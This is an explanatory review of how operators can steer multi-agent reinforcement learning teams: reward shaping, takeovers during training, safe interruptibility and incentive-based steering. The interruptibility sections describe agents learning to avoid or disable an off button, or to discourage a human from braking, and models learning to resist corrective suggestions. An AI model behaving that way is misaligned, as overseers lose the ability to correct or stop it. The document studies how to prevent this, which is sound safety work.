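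Teams of three agents trained with QMIX for 100,000 episodes, with five random seeds per condition. In Simple Spread, the agents had to cover three landmarks. In the foraging task, they succeeded if they picked up at least one food item together. In the StarCraft task, two groups of three marines fought each other in a simplified version of the usual simulator.

| Condition | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
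|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% ± 5.4 | 0.1% ± 0.2 | 98.8% ± 0.5 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% ± 3.0 | 95.0% ± 2.4 | 96.4% ± 4.3 |
| Phase freezing | 84.1% ± 4.6 | 94.4% ± 1.5 | 99.8% ± 0.4 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.2$ | 86.7% ± 2.7 | 95.9% ± 1.7 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |

The ranges are standard deviations across seeds. On Simple Spread, smoothing and freezing both beat training without shaping by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The collapse under naive updates was consistent, with every seed between 11.7 and 18.0 per cent.

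The cause of the collapse is much less certain. The extra rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the task reward, so they didn't outweigh it. Keddouri and colleagues blame the mixed replay buffer and a reward that changed faster than the team could adapt. But when they replaced QMIX with VDN and kept the rest of the set-up, success fell only from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent, so mixed rewards alone can't explain the size of the drop under QMIX. The success of smoothing suggests that the changes from one episode to the next were also a cause. Smoothing at this setting hardly delays a new instruction, so it probably helped mainly by evening out those changes. A run with recomputed rewards would have tested the buffer explanation directly.

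The smoothing setting also needs more testing. The researchers chose $\alpha=0.2$ after trying six values on Simple Spread with one seed each. Final success was 42.0 per cent at 0.1, 86.0 at 0.2, 57.5 at 0.3 and 85.0 at 0.5. This pattern is so irregular that chance probably played a large part, and 0.2 may not work elsewhere.

In the foraging task, the reward was correct but so rare that the team trained without shaping almost never found it. Every form of shaping solved this, including naive updates. The researchers didn't test fixed weights chosen by hand, and they acknowledge that these might have done just as well. In StarCraft, the team trained without shaping was already close to perfect, and the small gains from smoothing and freezing weren't statistically significant.

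From these results, Keddouri and colleagues propose three regimes: shaping is essential when the unshaped team fails, helpful but risky when it is fairly competent, and largely unnecessary when it is nearly perfect. They call this an organising hypothesis because they tested only one task per regime. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how often the agents get a reward and how long an episode lasts. The algorithm matters as well, since an unshaped VDN team succeeded in 49.6 per cent of foraging episodes, compared with 0.1 per cent for QMIX. Most of the shaped VDN runs on this task failed to finish, so it is unclear how shaping affects VDN there.

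A smaller experiment is closer to what an operator would do. The researchers took a trained Simple Spread team with a success rate of 80 per cent, switched the reward weights to match a new instruction, and trained it for 5,000 more episodes with those weights fixed. They tested three instructions separately, and success fell to 0, 0.5 and 0 per cent. They concluded that human overrides and reports on the team's behaviour are safer than retraining. However, no comparison team continued training with its old weights, so restarting the training may have caused some or all of the collapse. Neither freezing nor smoothing is an obvious remedy, because the weights changed only once.

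### What a wrong reward needs instead

The success rates in the table measure performance on the original task, not whether the teams followed their instructions. With potential-based shaping, there is little reason to expect the instructions to have a lasting effect. Suppose the potential drops by 5 when agents crowd together. The team loses about 5 points when the crowding starts and gets about 5 back when the agents separate, so the net penalty for crowding is almost zero.

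Shaping can change the goal only if it breaks the condition that makes it safe, as when an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. After 25 steps with a discount of 0.99, the final potential still counts for 78 per cent of its value, so a team could gain by finishing in a state with high potential.

Shaping therefore can't repair a misspecified reward. If the reward ranks the wrong joint policy first, it will still do so after shaping changes every return by the same constant. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for learning medical treatment from recorded data, similarly argues that preserving the best policy makes sense only if the original reward already defines ideal behaviour.

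In the wildfire example, no potential will make a team that saves the village and 39 trees outscore one that saves 40 trees but loses the village. Adding a bonus of 5 points at the end of any episode in which the village survives would, by 44 points to 40. No penalty elsewhere in the episode cancels this bonus, so it changes the goal.

The guarantee that comes with shaping no longer holds when the goal changes. A new bonus can also be flawed, as the onion term in the simulated kitchen was, so the operator should again compare the new scores with their own judgement of the recordings. The team's conventions may also stop being equilibria, in which case the agents may have to learn to coordinate again.

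The team also has more to relearn when the task reward changes than when only the potential does. Changing the potential shifts the correct values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. A new task reward may change which action is best, and the agents have to explore to find it. The old rewards in the buffer are then for the wrong goal, so recomputing or clearing them matters more.

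Changing the reward also takes the operator's time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* suggests that correcting the reward for a few kinds of step may be enough. In its single-agent tests, learning such a correction took far fewer human comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

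## Taking over agents' actions during training

An operator who sees an aircraft heading for the wrong fire can take the controls and fly it elsewhere, without waiting for the team to learn from a new reward. But the team is still learning, so the software also has to handle the steps the operator flew.

How the agents should learn from a takeover depends on why the operator stepped in. If the aircraft was wasting time and the operator knew a better route, the takeover is advice, and the agents should learn to fly that way themselves. If the operator called the aircraft back because a rescue helicopter needed the airspace, the takeover is an interruption. The helicopter has nothing to do with the task, so the agents shouldn't learn to stay away from that part of the island. The recorded steps can look identical in the two cases, but a learning method that suits one may handle the other badly.

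### A controller for the wildfire team

Siedler and Gemp use takeovers as advice. At regular intervals during training, the following happens:

1. The software describes the situation in short sentences, giving each aircraft's position on a three-by-three map and the position of any fire that one of them has detected.
2. A controller issues instructions. The rule-based controller always asks for each aircraft to go to its closest fire. The natural-language controller is a language model that stands in for a person and writes a strategy for putting out all the fires.
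3. Another call to a language model, the mediator, turns the instructions into a target for each aircraft, such as "bottom left".
4. Commands towards that target replace the aircraft's own actions for a limited time.
5. The learned policy flies the aircraft until the next intervention.

Three aircraft trained with PPO for 300,000 steps, the equivalent of 100 full-length episodes. This run is short, so the results mostly show how quickly a team starts to learn. Siedler and Gemp repeated each condition ten times with different random seeds. They used two small language models, Pharia-1 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). No person gave any instructions.

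| Controller | Language model | Episode reward | Reward for putting out trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 | 1.18 ± 0.16 |
| Rule-based | Pharia-1 | 438 ± 43 | 13.75 ± 1.38 |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 | 376 ± 22 | 15.76 ± 1.76 |
| Natural language | Pharia-1 | 372 ± 24 | 5.89 ± 0.79 |
| Natural language | Llama 3.1 | 331 ± 40 | 6.73 ± 0.81 |

The two reward columns are probably on different scales, since one burning tree was worth up to 1,000 points in these runs, but they are still useful for comparing the controllers.

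Every team with a controller did better than the team without one, and the simple rule beat the written strategies with both language models. The original abstract ranked the natural-language controller above the rule, which contradicts the table. The February 2026 version corrects the abstract, but its conclusion still ranks language guidance above rules.

The rule could be expected to do well because the reward was almost entirely for putting out burning trees, and the rule sent each aircraft to the nearest ones. The written strategies often involved surrounding a fire and wetting the trees in its path. That might be sensible in a real fire, but each wetted tree earned only 0.1 points here.

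The strategies themselves may have mattered less than one would expect. In the samples that Siedler and Gemp print, Llama's strategies are mostly coherent. One sends an aircraft to the fire and the other two to either side of it. Pharia's are often garbled, and one tells the same aircraft to go to both the top right corner and the top centre. Yet Pharia's natural-language teams earned the higher episode reward, although they earned slightly less for putting out trees. Perhaps part of the benefit came from keeping the aircraft over the island, because leaving the map carried a 100-point penalty. A controller that chose targets at random would be a good test of this.

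Siedler and Gemp also tried the rule-based controller with teams of four, five and six aircraft. Performance fell gradually as the teams grew, but their relative advantage over uncontrolled teams increased. This makes some sense if a central controller mainly helps the aircraft divide up the work.

### How much the team learned

The scores come from training, when the controllers were still flying the aircraft at least 60 per cent of the time. The first version of the paper reports a takeover every 300 steps, lasting about 200 steps. The February 2026 version changes this to every 200 steps, lasting about 120, although the results are the same.

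The higher scores could therefore come from the controller's good flying, with no improvement in the learned policy. Suppose the policy stayed as good as the uncontrolled team's, which scored 238 points per episode, and flew 40 per cent of the time. If rewards build up evenly, it would contribute about 95 points. To reach 438, the controller would have to contribute the other 343, which is equivalent to scoring about 570 over a whole episode. That may be possible for a program that sends aircraft straight to the nearest fire. The team may well have learned something too, but measuring how much would require scoring it with the controller switched off.

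Siedler and Gemp introduce their method as an answer to misspecified rewards and changing goals, but their experiment tests only whether advice helps a team collect its existing reward. All the teams trained and were scored on the same reward, which did not change during the experiment. The prompt for the written strategies mentioned where the village was, although protecting it earned nothing.

A real operator who intervened every 200 or 300 steps would also have to give 1,000 to 1,500 strategies per training run. At 30 seconds each, that would take 8 to 12 hours of continuous instruction.

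### What PPO learns from someone else's flying

Siedler and Gemp store the controller's actions as "regular transitions" and describe the training as fully on-policy. On-policy training normally means that the current policy chose the actions it learns from. Here the policy didn't choose most of them, which changes what PPO does.

Normally, an action appears in the data about as often as the policy chooses it. Suppose the policy turns an aircraft towards the fire 2 per cent of the time at some point over the island. In 100 passes, PPO would train on about two turns. If the controller makes the aircraft turn every time, PPO trains on 100, and the action has 50 times its normal influence on the update.

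In symbols, let $\mu(a\mid h)$ be the probability that action $a$ was actually flown after history $h$. At the start of an update, the average push on the policy is

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\,A(h,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change to the network that makes the action more likely. In ordinary PPO, $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same. During a takeover, $\mu$ belongs to the controller.

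If the turn brings more reward than usual, the extra weight helps the team learn quickly from something it would rarely have tried. PPO's clipping limits the speed. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it removes the incentive to raise a probability of 2 per cent above about 2.4 per cent in one update, so reaching 50 per cent would take about 18 such updates. The wildfire runs were long enough, since 300,000 steps at 9,000 per batch allow 33 updates.

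If the turn brings less reward than usual, the same extra weight teaches the team to avoid it. An operator who keeps sending aircraft to guard a village worth zero points therefore makes the team learn even faster to avoid guarding it.

The standard correction weights each action by the agent's probability of choosing it divided by the controller's. Here the controller always turned, so its probability is 1 and each turn gets a weight of 0.02. The 100 turns together then count as much as the usual two. But this also removes the extra weight that made the advice useful, so it isn't an obvious improvement for someone who wants the team to learn from takeovers.

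Credit can also go to the wrong actions. PPO's advantage for an action includes what happens over the following steps, and in the wildfire settings an unexpectedly good reward 10 steps later counts for 54 per cent of its value. If an aircraft circles aimlessly and the controller then flies it to a fire, the last few steps of circling get some of the credit.

The aircraft may be unable to learn what the controller is doing, because the controller pools what all three aircraft have detected. It may send the first aircraft north because the second has seen a fire there, while the first sees only healthy trees below. The first aircraft's policy gets no input about the fire, so at best it learns to turn north over those trees whether or not there is a fire to the north.

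Siedler and Gemp chose not to treat the commands as expert demonstrations, which is reasonable when they come from a small language model but may not be when they come from a fire chief. An operator who trusts their own flying more than the reward could have the policy imitate it, so that training makes the operator's actions more likely regardless of how they scored. If those actions scored worse than the alternatives, ordinary reward training on the remaining steps would still move the team away from them.

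### Blocking actions and rewarding good habits

An operator can also advise an agent by blocking certain actions. In the single-agent framework of Abel and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid that contains pits of lava. If it tries to step into one, the operator blocks the move. The agent stays where it is but receives a penalty of at least 200 points, as if it had fallen in. The agent learns from the penalty to avoid that move, without any sign that a person was involved.

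The person needs only approximate estimates of how good each action is. Suppose each estimate is off by at most 5 points. If the person blocks only actions whose estimates are more than 10 points below their highest estimate, they will never block the best action, and any action they allow will be at most 20 points worse than the best. In general, if the estimates are off by at most $\beta$, the threshold is $2\beta$ and an allowed action is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. These losses can still add up over multiple steps.

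This is harder with a team because the value of an action depends on what the others do. Flying north may be an aircraft's best choice if the second aircraft flies south, but a waste of time otherwise. The person would need to know the estimated value of the joint action and what the other aircraft are about to do.

Another option is to leave the agents in control and pay them for having the right habits. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method they call LIGHT. In one StarCraft task, for example, a rule favours moving over attacking when a soldier's health falls below 15 or it has no attack available. The software compares the rule's preferences with the agent's own and subtracts the distance between them from its reward:

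$$r_i=-\left\lVert \phi(\text{rule's preferences})-\phi(\text{agent's preferences})\right\rVert$$

where $\phi$ converts both into a form that the software can compare. It then adds a weighted average of these terms to the team reward.

The "human expertise" in the title is somewhat indirect, because the researchers used decision trees to extract the rules from recordings of trained teams, then picked those that matched human knowledge. No person watched the agents or intervened. Wu and colleagues ran five random seeds per condition and report better results than five other algorithms in simulated foraging and StarCraft, mainly where the team reward was rare. They treat that reward as correct. The added term isn't potential-based, so a bad rule could change the team's goal.

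### Stopping an agent without teaching it to resist

After an interruption, the agents should carry on as if it had never happened. But if an agent receives less reward whenever someone stops it, it may learn to avoid the person or disable the button that stops it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proposed a definition of an agent that doesn't do this, which they called safe interruptibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

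Their model has three parts. A function $I(s)$ is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. An interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ says what the agent does when stopped, such as flying back to base. A number $\theta_t$ below 1 gives the probability that the agent obeys at time $t$. The agent's behaviour is then

$$\pi_t^{\text{actual}}=\begin{cases}\pi^{\text{INT}} & \text{with probability } \theta_t I(s)\\ \pi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

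The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ eventually becomes the best one for a world without interruptions, despite being interrupted during training. It sometimes ignores the button because it has to experience the uninterrupted task to learn it. The probability that it obeys approaches 1 as training goes on.

Whether an agent passes this test depends on small details of the learning rule. Suppose the short route to a fire is worth 10 points but crosses an area where the operator turns the aircraft back half the time, and turning back earns 0. A longer route is worth 7. Q-learning updates the value of entering the area using the best available next action, which is to fly on, so the short route keeps its value of 10. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the aircraft actually takes next. Because that action is turning back half the time, the short route is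 worth only 5, and the aircraft learns to take the longer route and avoid the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. The modified Sarsa updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator forced a different one.

This works only if the software records the action the aircraft actually took. If it records "fly on" when the operator turned the aircraft back, Q-learning will estimate that flying on earns 5 on average. Abel and colleagues deliberately do something similar when they attach a penalty to the blocked action so that the agent learns from the block.

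### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

A team can fail this test even if each agent passes it alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both learn to drive fast while keeping a safe distance. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely. If there is then snow on the road, Adam is afraid to brake even though his brake works.

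Nobody interrupted Bob's car. Its learning algorithm treated Adam's braking as part of the traffic, so a rule that handles only interruptions of that car wouldn't have helped.

A numerical example shows the same mechanism. Two aircraft can put out a large fire together, which earns 10. If the operator recalls the second aircraft, the first earns 0 at the large fire. The first could instead put out a small fire alone, which always earns 5. Suppose the operator recalls the second aircraft 60 per cent of the time.

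| What the first aircraft learns from | Value of the large fire | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Its own actions only | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | Small fire |
| Both aircraft's actions | 10 with its teammate, 0 without | Large fire, if it expects its teammate |
| Its own actions, without the interrupted steps | 10 | Large fire |

If the first aircraft sees only its own actions, it can't tell a recall from bad luck. The large fire looks unreliable, and if recalls happen more than half the time, the aircraft switches to the small one. If the recalls stop, it will keep choosing the small fire until it has tried the large one often enough to correct its estimate of the large one, which could take a long time in a trained team that rarely explores.

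### A definition for teams

Orseau and Armstrong's definition refers to the best policy, but in a team the best policy for one agent depends on what the others are doing, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility by the learning steps themselves. Their version, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. The agents must be able to keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions. And once we know an agent's state and recorded action, the interruption rate must make no difference to how its values change:

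$$P(Q^{i}_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t,\theta)=P(Q^{i}_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Here $Q_t$ stands for all the agents' current values, and $a_t$ is the joint action for an agent that sees its teammates or the agent's own action for one that doesn't.

Agents that record the joint action meet the conditions if they explore enough and use what El Mhamdi and colleagues call a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if its updates and data don't depend on the interruption rate, given the state, the current values and the joint action. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. In the example, a recall affects how often the first aircraft gets the 10 and the 0, but not which joint action leads to each.

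Even with correct values, the first aircraft may not choose sensibly, because it still has to predict whether its teammate will be at the large fire. If it bases this prediction on how often the teammate has turned up before, the 60 per cent still affects its choice. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition would then have to cover the predictions as well as the values.

Agents that record only their own actions fail the test, even with Q-learning. The proof uses a game with one state and two agents, each with two actions, in which two of the four combinations give a reward. Forcing one agent to repeat an action changes how often each of the other agent's actions is rewarded, so the values the other agent learns depend on the interruption rate. Many practical systems use independent learners like these because recording joint actions becomes computationally demanding.

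Exploration also takes many steps. The proof covers the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and it relies only on the steps where all the agents explore together. If each of three agents explores 10 per cent of the time and obeys half the interruptions, all three explore without interruption on only one step in 8,000. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect real operators to interrupt much less, so faster learning should be possible in practice.

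The definition also allows interruptions to affect which convention the team learns. They can't create a new equilibrium, but they can give the team more practice at one than another. If an operator often recalls the first aircraft from the north, the team might learn to always send it south, even if both arrangements earn the same reward.

### Leaving out the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues address this for independent learners by sending every agent a signal after each step that shows whether the operator interrupted anyone. If so, all the agents discard that step. They proved that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy the definition. In the example, the first aircraft learns only from the steps where its teammate was free to fly, so it correctly values the large fire at 10.

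Every agent on the team has to receive the signal. If only the second aircraft discards the steps on which the operator recalled it, the first aircraft still learns from those steps, and its estimate stays at 4.

The operator also has to decide whether to interrupt before seeing how the step turns out. Suppose dropping water near the village succeeds half the time and creates a dangerous cloud of steam the other half. If the software marks steps as interrupted whenever steam appears and then deletes those steps, the team will learn that dropping water there always works. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because in their model the interruption depends on the situation before the action.

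The team also needs some experience of each situation without the operator taking over. If the operator takes over every time an aircraft approaches the village, the team never learns what to do there. That may be acceptable while the operator is present, but once the operator leaves, the aircraft will be least prepared for the situations that worried the operator most.

Deleting steps can waste a lot of data. At the wildfire takeover rate of 60 per cent of steps, the team would keep 40 per cent of steps if the operator always took over all three aircraft together. If the operator took over each aircraft independently at that rate, all three would be free on only 6.4 per cent of steps.

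### What happens with larger networks

These results apply to agents that see the full state and keep a separate value for each state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks as an open problem. They expect that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

VDN and QMIX, two commonly used team algorithms, record the joint action during training, but they have to build the team's value from one value per agent. They can't represent the payoffs of the two fires accurately this way, because the large fire is better when the teammate flies and worse when it doesn't. If the first aircraft tries both fires equally often and the second is away 60 per cent of the time, VDN's best fit puts the large fire 1 point below the small one, the same mistake the independent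 learner makes.

QMIX is more flexible, but its condition doesn't allow one agent's better choice to depend on another's action in this way. If neither the agents nor the mixing network receives information about the recall, QMIX's best fit to the same data also switches to the small fire once recalls pass 50 per cent. In this example, deleting the interrupted steps from the replay buffer solves the problem for both algorithms.

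PPO needs a further change because its advantage estimate for each step includes rewards from later steps. If the software deleted only the takeover steps, the takeover would still affect the advantages of the steps just before it. The software could instead end the recorded trajectory where the takeover begins and use the estimated value of that state in place of the rewards that followed. The value estimates would also have to be learned from uninterrupted flying. This approach follows the same logic as the proof for Q-learning, but that proof doesn't cover PPO.

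### When agents should take interruptions into account

Adapting to interruptions can be the better choice for a team. If the operator will go on recalling the second aircraft 60 per cent of the time, the first earns more by going to the small fire, an average of 5 points against 4 for the large one. A safely interruptible team would keep going to the large fire and earn less, because El Mhamdi and colleagues want agents to learn how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

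Ignoring interruptions during learning is probably worth the drawback when the agents can influence the operator. Bob's car makes it dangerous for Adam to brake, but the aircraft that picks the small fire doesn't make a recall any harder. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, because in both it just finds the behaviour that earns more reward. El Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that a malicious Adam could use his brake to teach Bob's car bad behaviour, and ignoring interruptions protects against this too.

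But safe interruptibility doesn't correct a wrong reward. It is meant to make the team learn what it would have learned without the operator. If the operator keeps stopping aircraft because they neglect the village, a safely interruptible team will go back to neglecting it whenever the operator stops intervening. The operator also has to change the reward, or treat the takeovers as advice, using a method that doesn't score them by the old reward.

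An interface could have two buttons for the operator to indicate which kind of takeover they mean. One would make the software keep the steps and train the policy to imitate them, and the other would make it delete the steps for the whole team. The operator wouldn't need to know machine learning, but would have to choose correctly in a hurry.

### Language models that judge the intervention

Later work applies interruptibility to conversations. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train a language model to solve problems while another model makes suggestions. In one task, the players see four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9, and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to turn over U and 9. In their example, the partner suggests turning over the 8, which can't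 break the rule whatever is on the back.

They argue that standard training is generally not optimal here, because it treats a suggestion as just more text to respond to, without working out whether following it would help. Their method adds a penalty to PPO. The software runs the model twice, once normally and once with a note saying that the suggestion won't help. The penalty grows with the difference between the two answers:

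$$\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_{\text{note}},z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the suggestion, $s_{\text{note}}$ is the conversation with the note added, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the model would turn over the 8 with a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 with the note. The penalty is then about $1.76\lambda$. If the probability is 0.1 both times, there is no penalty. The model can still follow a good suggestion if the task reward outweighs the penalty.

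Nath and Krishnaswamy report that, on average, models trained this way solved more tasks and reached agreement with their partners more often. The partners were also language models, and only one model in each pair was learning, so the setup isn't cooperative MARL.

They describe these models as safely interruptible, but they use the term differently from Orseau and Armstrong, whose definition requires an agent to obey the button more and more reliably and not learn from it. Here the model decides whether to go along with the intervention, which is useful when a partner is often wrong and the task reward is right. But if an operator were correcting a wrong task reward, the model would learn to resist any suggestion that lowered its score.

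## Steering the team through one agent or through added incentives

Controlling a whole team's actions requires constant attention. An operator may instead be able to influence just one agent and let its teammates adapt. How well this works depends on how firmly the team has already settled on another way of coordinating.

### A bonus for one agent

Two agents each choose A or B at the same time. Each earns 10 if the choices match and nothing if they differ, so A and B are equally good conventions. The operator wants B and gives agent 1 a bonus of 1 whenever it chooses B.

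Let $p$ be the probability that agent 2 chooses B. Agent 1 prefers B if

$$10p+1>10(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.45$$

Without the bonus, it prefers B only if $p$ is above 0.5.

Early in training, this small change can shift the team from A to B. Suppose both agents begin by choosing B 48 per cent of the time and learn by small gradient steps. Without the bonus, both drift to A. With it, B is better by 0.6 for agent 1, while A is still better by 0.4 for agent 2. Agent 1 therefore moves towards B faster than agent 2 moves away from it, and agent 2 soon starts moving towards B too. If the starting probabilities are random, the bonus raises the share of runs that end at B from 50 to about 55 per cent.

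The same bonus has no effect once both agents have settled on A. If agent 2 chooses B only 5 per cent of the time, agent 1 can expect 1.5 from B and 9.5 from A. The operator would need a bonus of more than 9, or more than 10 if agent 2 never chose B. With a bonus that large, agent 1 would switch first and agent 2 would follow. The operator could then remove the bonus, because neither agent would gain by switching back to A on its own.

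The bonus has to cover what the first agent loses by switching alone, which may be much less than 10. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two companies share a warehouse. They earn 9 each if both save space and 5 each if both work for speed. If only one saves space, it earns 3 and the other earns 6. A company that switches alone from speed to space loses 2, so a bonus slightly above 2 would be enough to move both companies from 5 to 9.

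### Relevance graphs and the targeted agent

Liu and colleagues propose targeted intervention, in which the operator gives one agent a second goal and relies on the others to adapt. They analyse the method with a multi-agent influence diagram, which shows each agent's decisions, what it knows when making them, and what affects its payoff.

They illustrate these diagrams with a story from Koller and Milch (2003). Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the sea, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and may hire a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not what condition the tree is in.

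A relevance graph keeps only the decisions. It has an arrow from one decision to another if an agent has to know how the first is made in order to make the second well. An arrow runs from Bob's decision about the doctor to Alice's decision about the patio. Alice can infer from a visit that the tree is sick if Bob calls a doctor only for sick trees, but not if he calls one every year.

When the arrows form no cycle, the decisions can be solved one at a time, starting with one that doesn't depend on any other. In the game with A and B, each agent's best rule depends on the other's, so the arrows run both ways and neither decision can be solved first. Independent learners keep adjusting to partners that are also adjusting, and may end up with policies that don't match. Centralised training avoids this by solving all the decisions in a cycle together.

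Liu and colleagues instead add a "pre-decision" just before the targeted agent's own decision. A small network makes it from the agent's observations and a signal about the second goal, then passes the result to the agent's value estimates. In their experiments, the signal is a bonus that measures how well the agent is meeting the second goal. The agent trains on both this bonus and the task reward.

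They draw the steered team's relevance graph without a cycle and conclude that such a team should be easier to train with independent learners. In the game with A and B, this is fully convincing only if the bonus exceeds 10. With a bonus of 1, agent 1 still does better by matching a partner that always chooses A, so its best choice still depends on its partner's rule. The graph shows whether one decision depends on another but not how strongly, so the operator can't use it to work out how large the bonus should be.

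The graph also suggests training the targeted agent first and then having the others adapt to it. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work.

### The causal effect

The aim of the intervention is to make the preferred equilibrium more likely. Let $U_{\text{tot}}$ be the task reward plus the bonus for the second goal, and $u^*$ the total at the preferred equilibrium. The causal effect of a pre-decision rule $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ is

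$$\Delta=P\big(U_{\text{tot}}=u^*\mid \text{do}(\sigma_{\text{pre}})\big)-P\big(U_{\text{tot}}=u^*\big)$$

where "do" means that someone imposes the rule from outside. In the game with A and B, $u^*$ is 11, which the team can get only by matching on B. If steering raises the share of runs that end there from 50 to 55 per cent, the effect is 0.05. The largest possible effect would be 0.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that at least one intervention doesn't lower the probability of $u^*$ and that, under mild conditions, a best intervention exists. This is a weak guarantee, because doing nothing doesn't lower the probability either. The algorithm never calculates the causal effect. It trains the agents to maximise the task reward plus the bonus and relies on this to produce the preferred equilibrium.

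### Landmarks and card conventions

No people took part in the experiments. The researchers wrote each second goal as a formula, picked the targeted agent by hand and ran five random seeds.

In the first environment, a simple particle world, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks. One agent received a bonus for being close to a particular landmark, which left two of those assignments. In another version, the agent received the bonus for being close to the landmark farthest from its teammates.

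The second environment was the card game Hanabi, mostly with two players. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and the team has to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. Hints are limited, so good teams rely on conventions to get more out of them. The experiments used two:

- **5 Save:** a player whose teammate holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at should use a hint to point it out. There is only one 5 in each colour, so discarding it by mistake makes a perfect score impossible.
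- **The Chop:** a player who discards should discard the newest card that nobody has hinted at, so that the partner knows which card is at risk.

Targeted intervention compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Alternative | Task score with targeted intervention | Second goal with targeted intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, separate network for each agent | Generally higher | Generally higher |
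| The same bonus, without the pre-decision network | Higher | Similar |
| Steering every agent | Similar with two Hanabi players, higher with four | Often higher for each steered agent |

With targeted intervention, independent Q-learners did about as well as VDN in the particle world, and independent learners matched or beat centrally trained teams in Hanabi. These results fit the prediction from the relevance graph, but a bonus that only made one agent more predictable might have the same effect.

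Liu and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage over unsteered teams when all the agents in those teams shared one network, and performance was often similar. The method also did better on the task than two earlier methods that give every agent an extra reward, but Liu and colleagues ran one of these with only one of its two components.

The Hanabi results are less conclusive about the conventions than about the task score. The 5 Save formula subtracts 1 when the targeted agent gives a different hint while its teammate holds an unhinted 5. It subtracts nothing if the agent plays or discards a card, so an agent that never gives hints gets a perfect score. Likewise, an agent that never discards gets a perfect score for The Chop. The good task scores make such extreme behaviour unlikely, but the steered agents may still have improved their convention scores partly by giving fewer hints or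 discarding less.

The formula also measures only the targeted agent's behaviour, while a convention requires the partner to interpret the hint correctly as well. Liu and colleagues treat a high convention score as strong evidence that the team reached the preferred equilibrium, but an operator would have to watch both players to find out whether it did.

The choice of which agent to steer made a modest difference. In a version of the particle world where one agent was five times as fast as the other two, steering a slower agent worked slightly better than steering the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating, so making one of them more predictable helped more. An operator could try each agent in turn, since a run took about five minutes in the particle world and about an hour in Hanabi.

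The researchers added noise to the agents' estimates of which cards they held. Targeted intervention still helped when fairly strong noise was present in both training and testing. When much weaker noise appeared only in testing, most of the advantage disappeared, and the targeted agent no longer followed The Chop significantly better than an unsteered one. A team steered in a noise-free simulation may therefore need retesting with realistic sensors.

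### What the second goal can't do

Liu and colleagues assume that somebody can draw an accurate diagram of how the agents affect each other, which may be difficult in a complicated system. They also target only one agent, and it is the same agent throughout training.

The second goal must not conflict with the task, which is the most important restriction for an operator. Like potential-based shaping, the method can therefore select a convention but not correct a misspecified reward. In the wildfire simulation, the operator could use it to decide which aircraft takes the northern fire, if both arrangements score the same. It isn't designed to make an aircraft guard a village worth zero points, because guarding would lower the task reward. A large enough bonus might still make the aircraft guard the village, but the operator would then be adding a new reward for one agent, without any assurance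 about the rest of the task.

### Payments that change as the agents learn

A fixed bonus may be too small at the start and unnecessary later. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that watches the agents learn and adjusts their bonuses at every learning step. The mediator may be a government paying subsidies, and the agents may be companies or people.

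If the agents have joint policy $\pi_t$ and original rewards $r$, the mediator adds rewards $u_t$, and the agents then update their policies by some learning rule $f$:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid\pi_t,\ r+u_t)$$

The added rewards can't be negative and have a fixed upper limit. After $T$ steps, the mediator wants the final policy to score well on a goal function $G$, without having paid too much along the way. It therefore maximises

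$$\beta\,G(\pi_{T+1})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(\pi_t,u_t)$$

where $C$ is the amount the agents are expected to collect at each step and $\beta$ sets how much the goal matters compared with the cost. Paying 3 for B and 2 for A has the same effect on the gradient learners in the study as paying 1 for B and nothing for A, but it costs more, so the best strategy avoids it.

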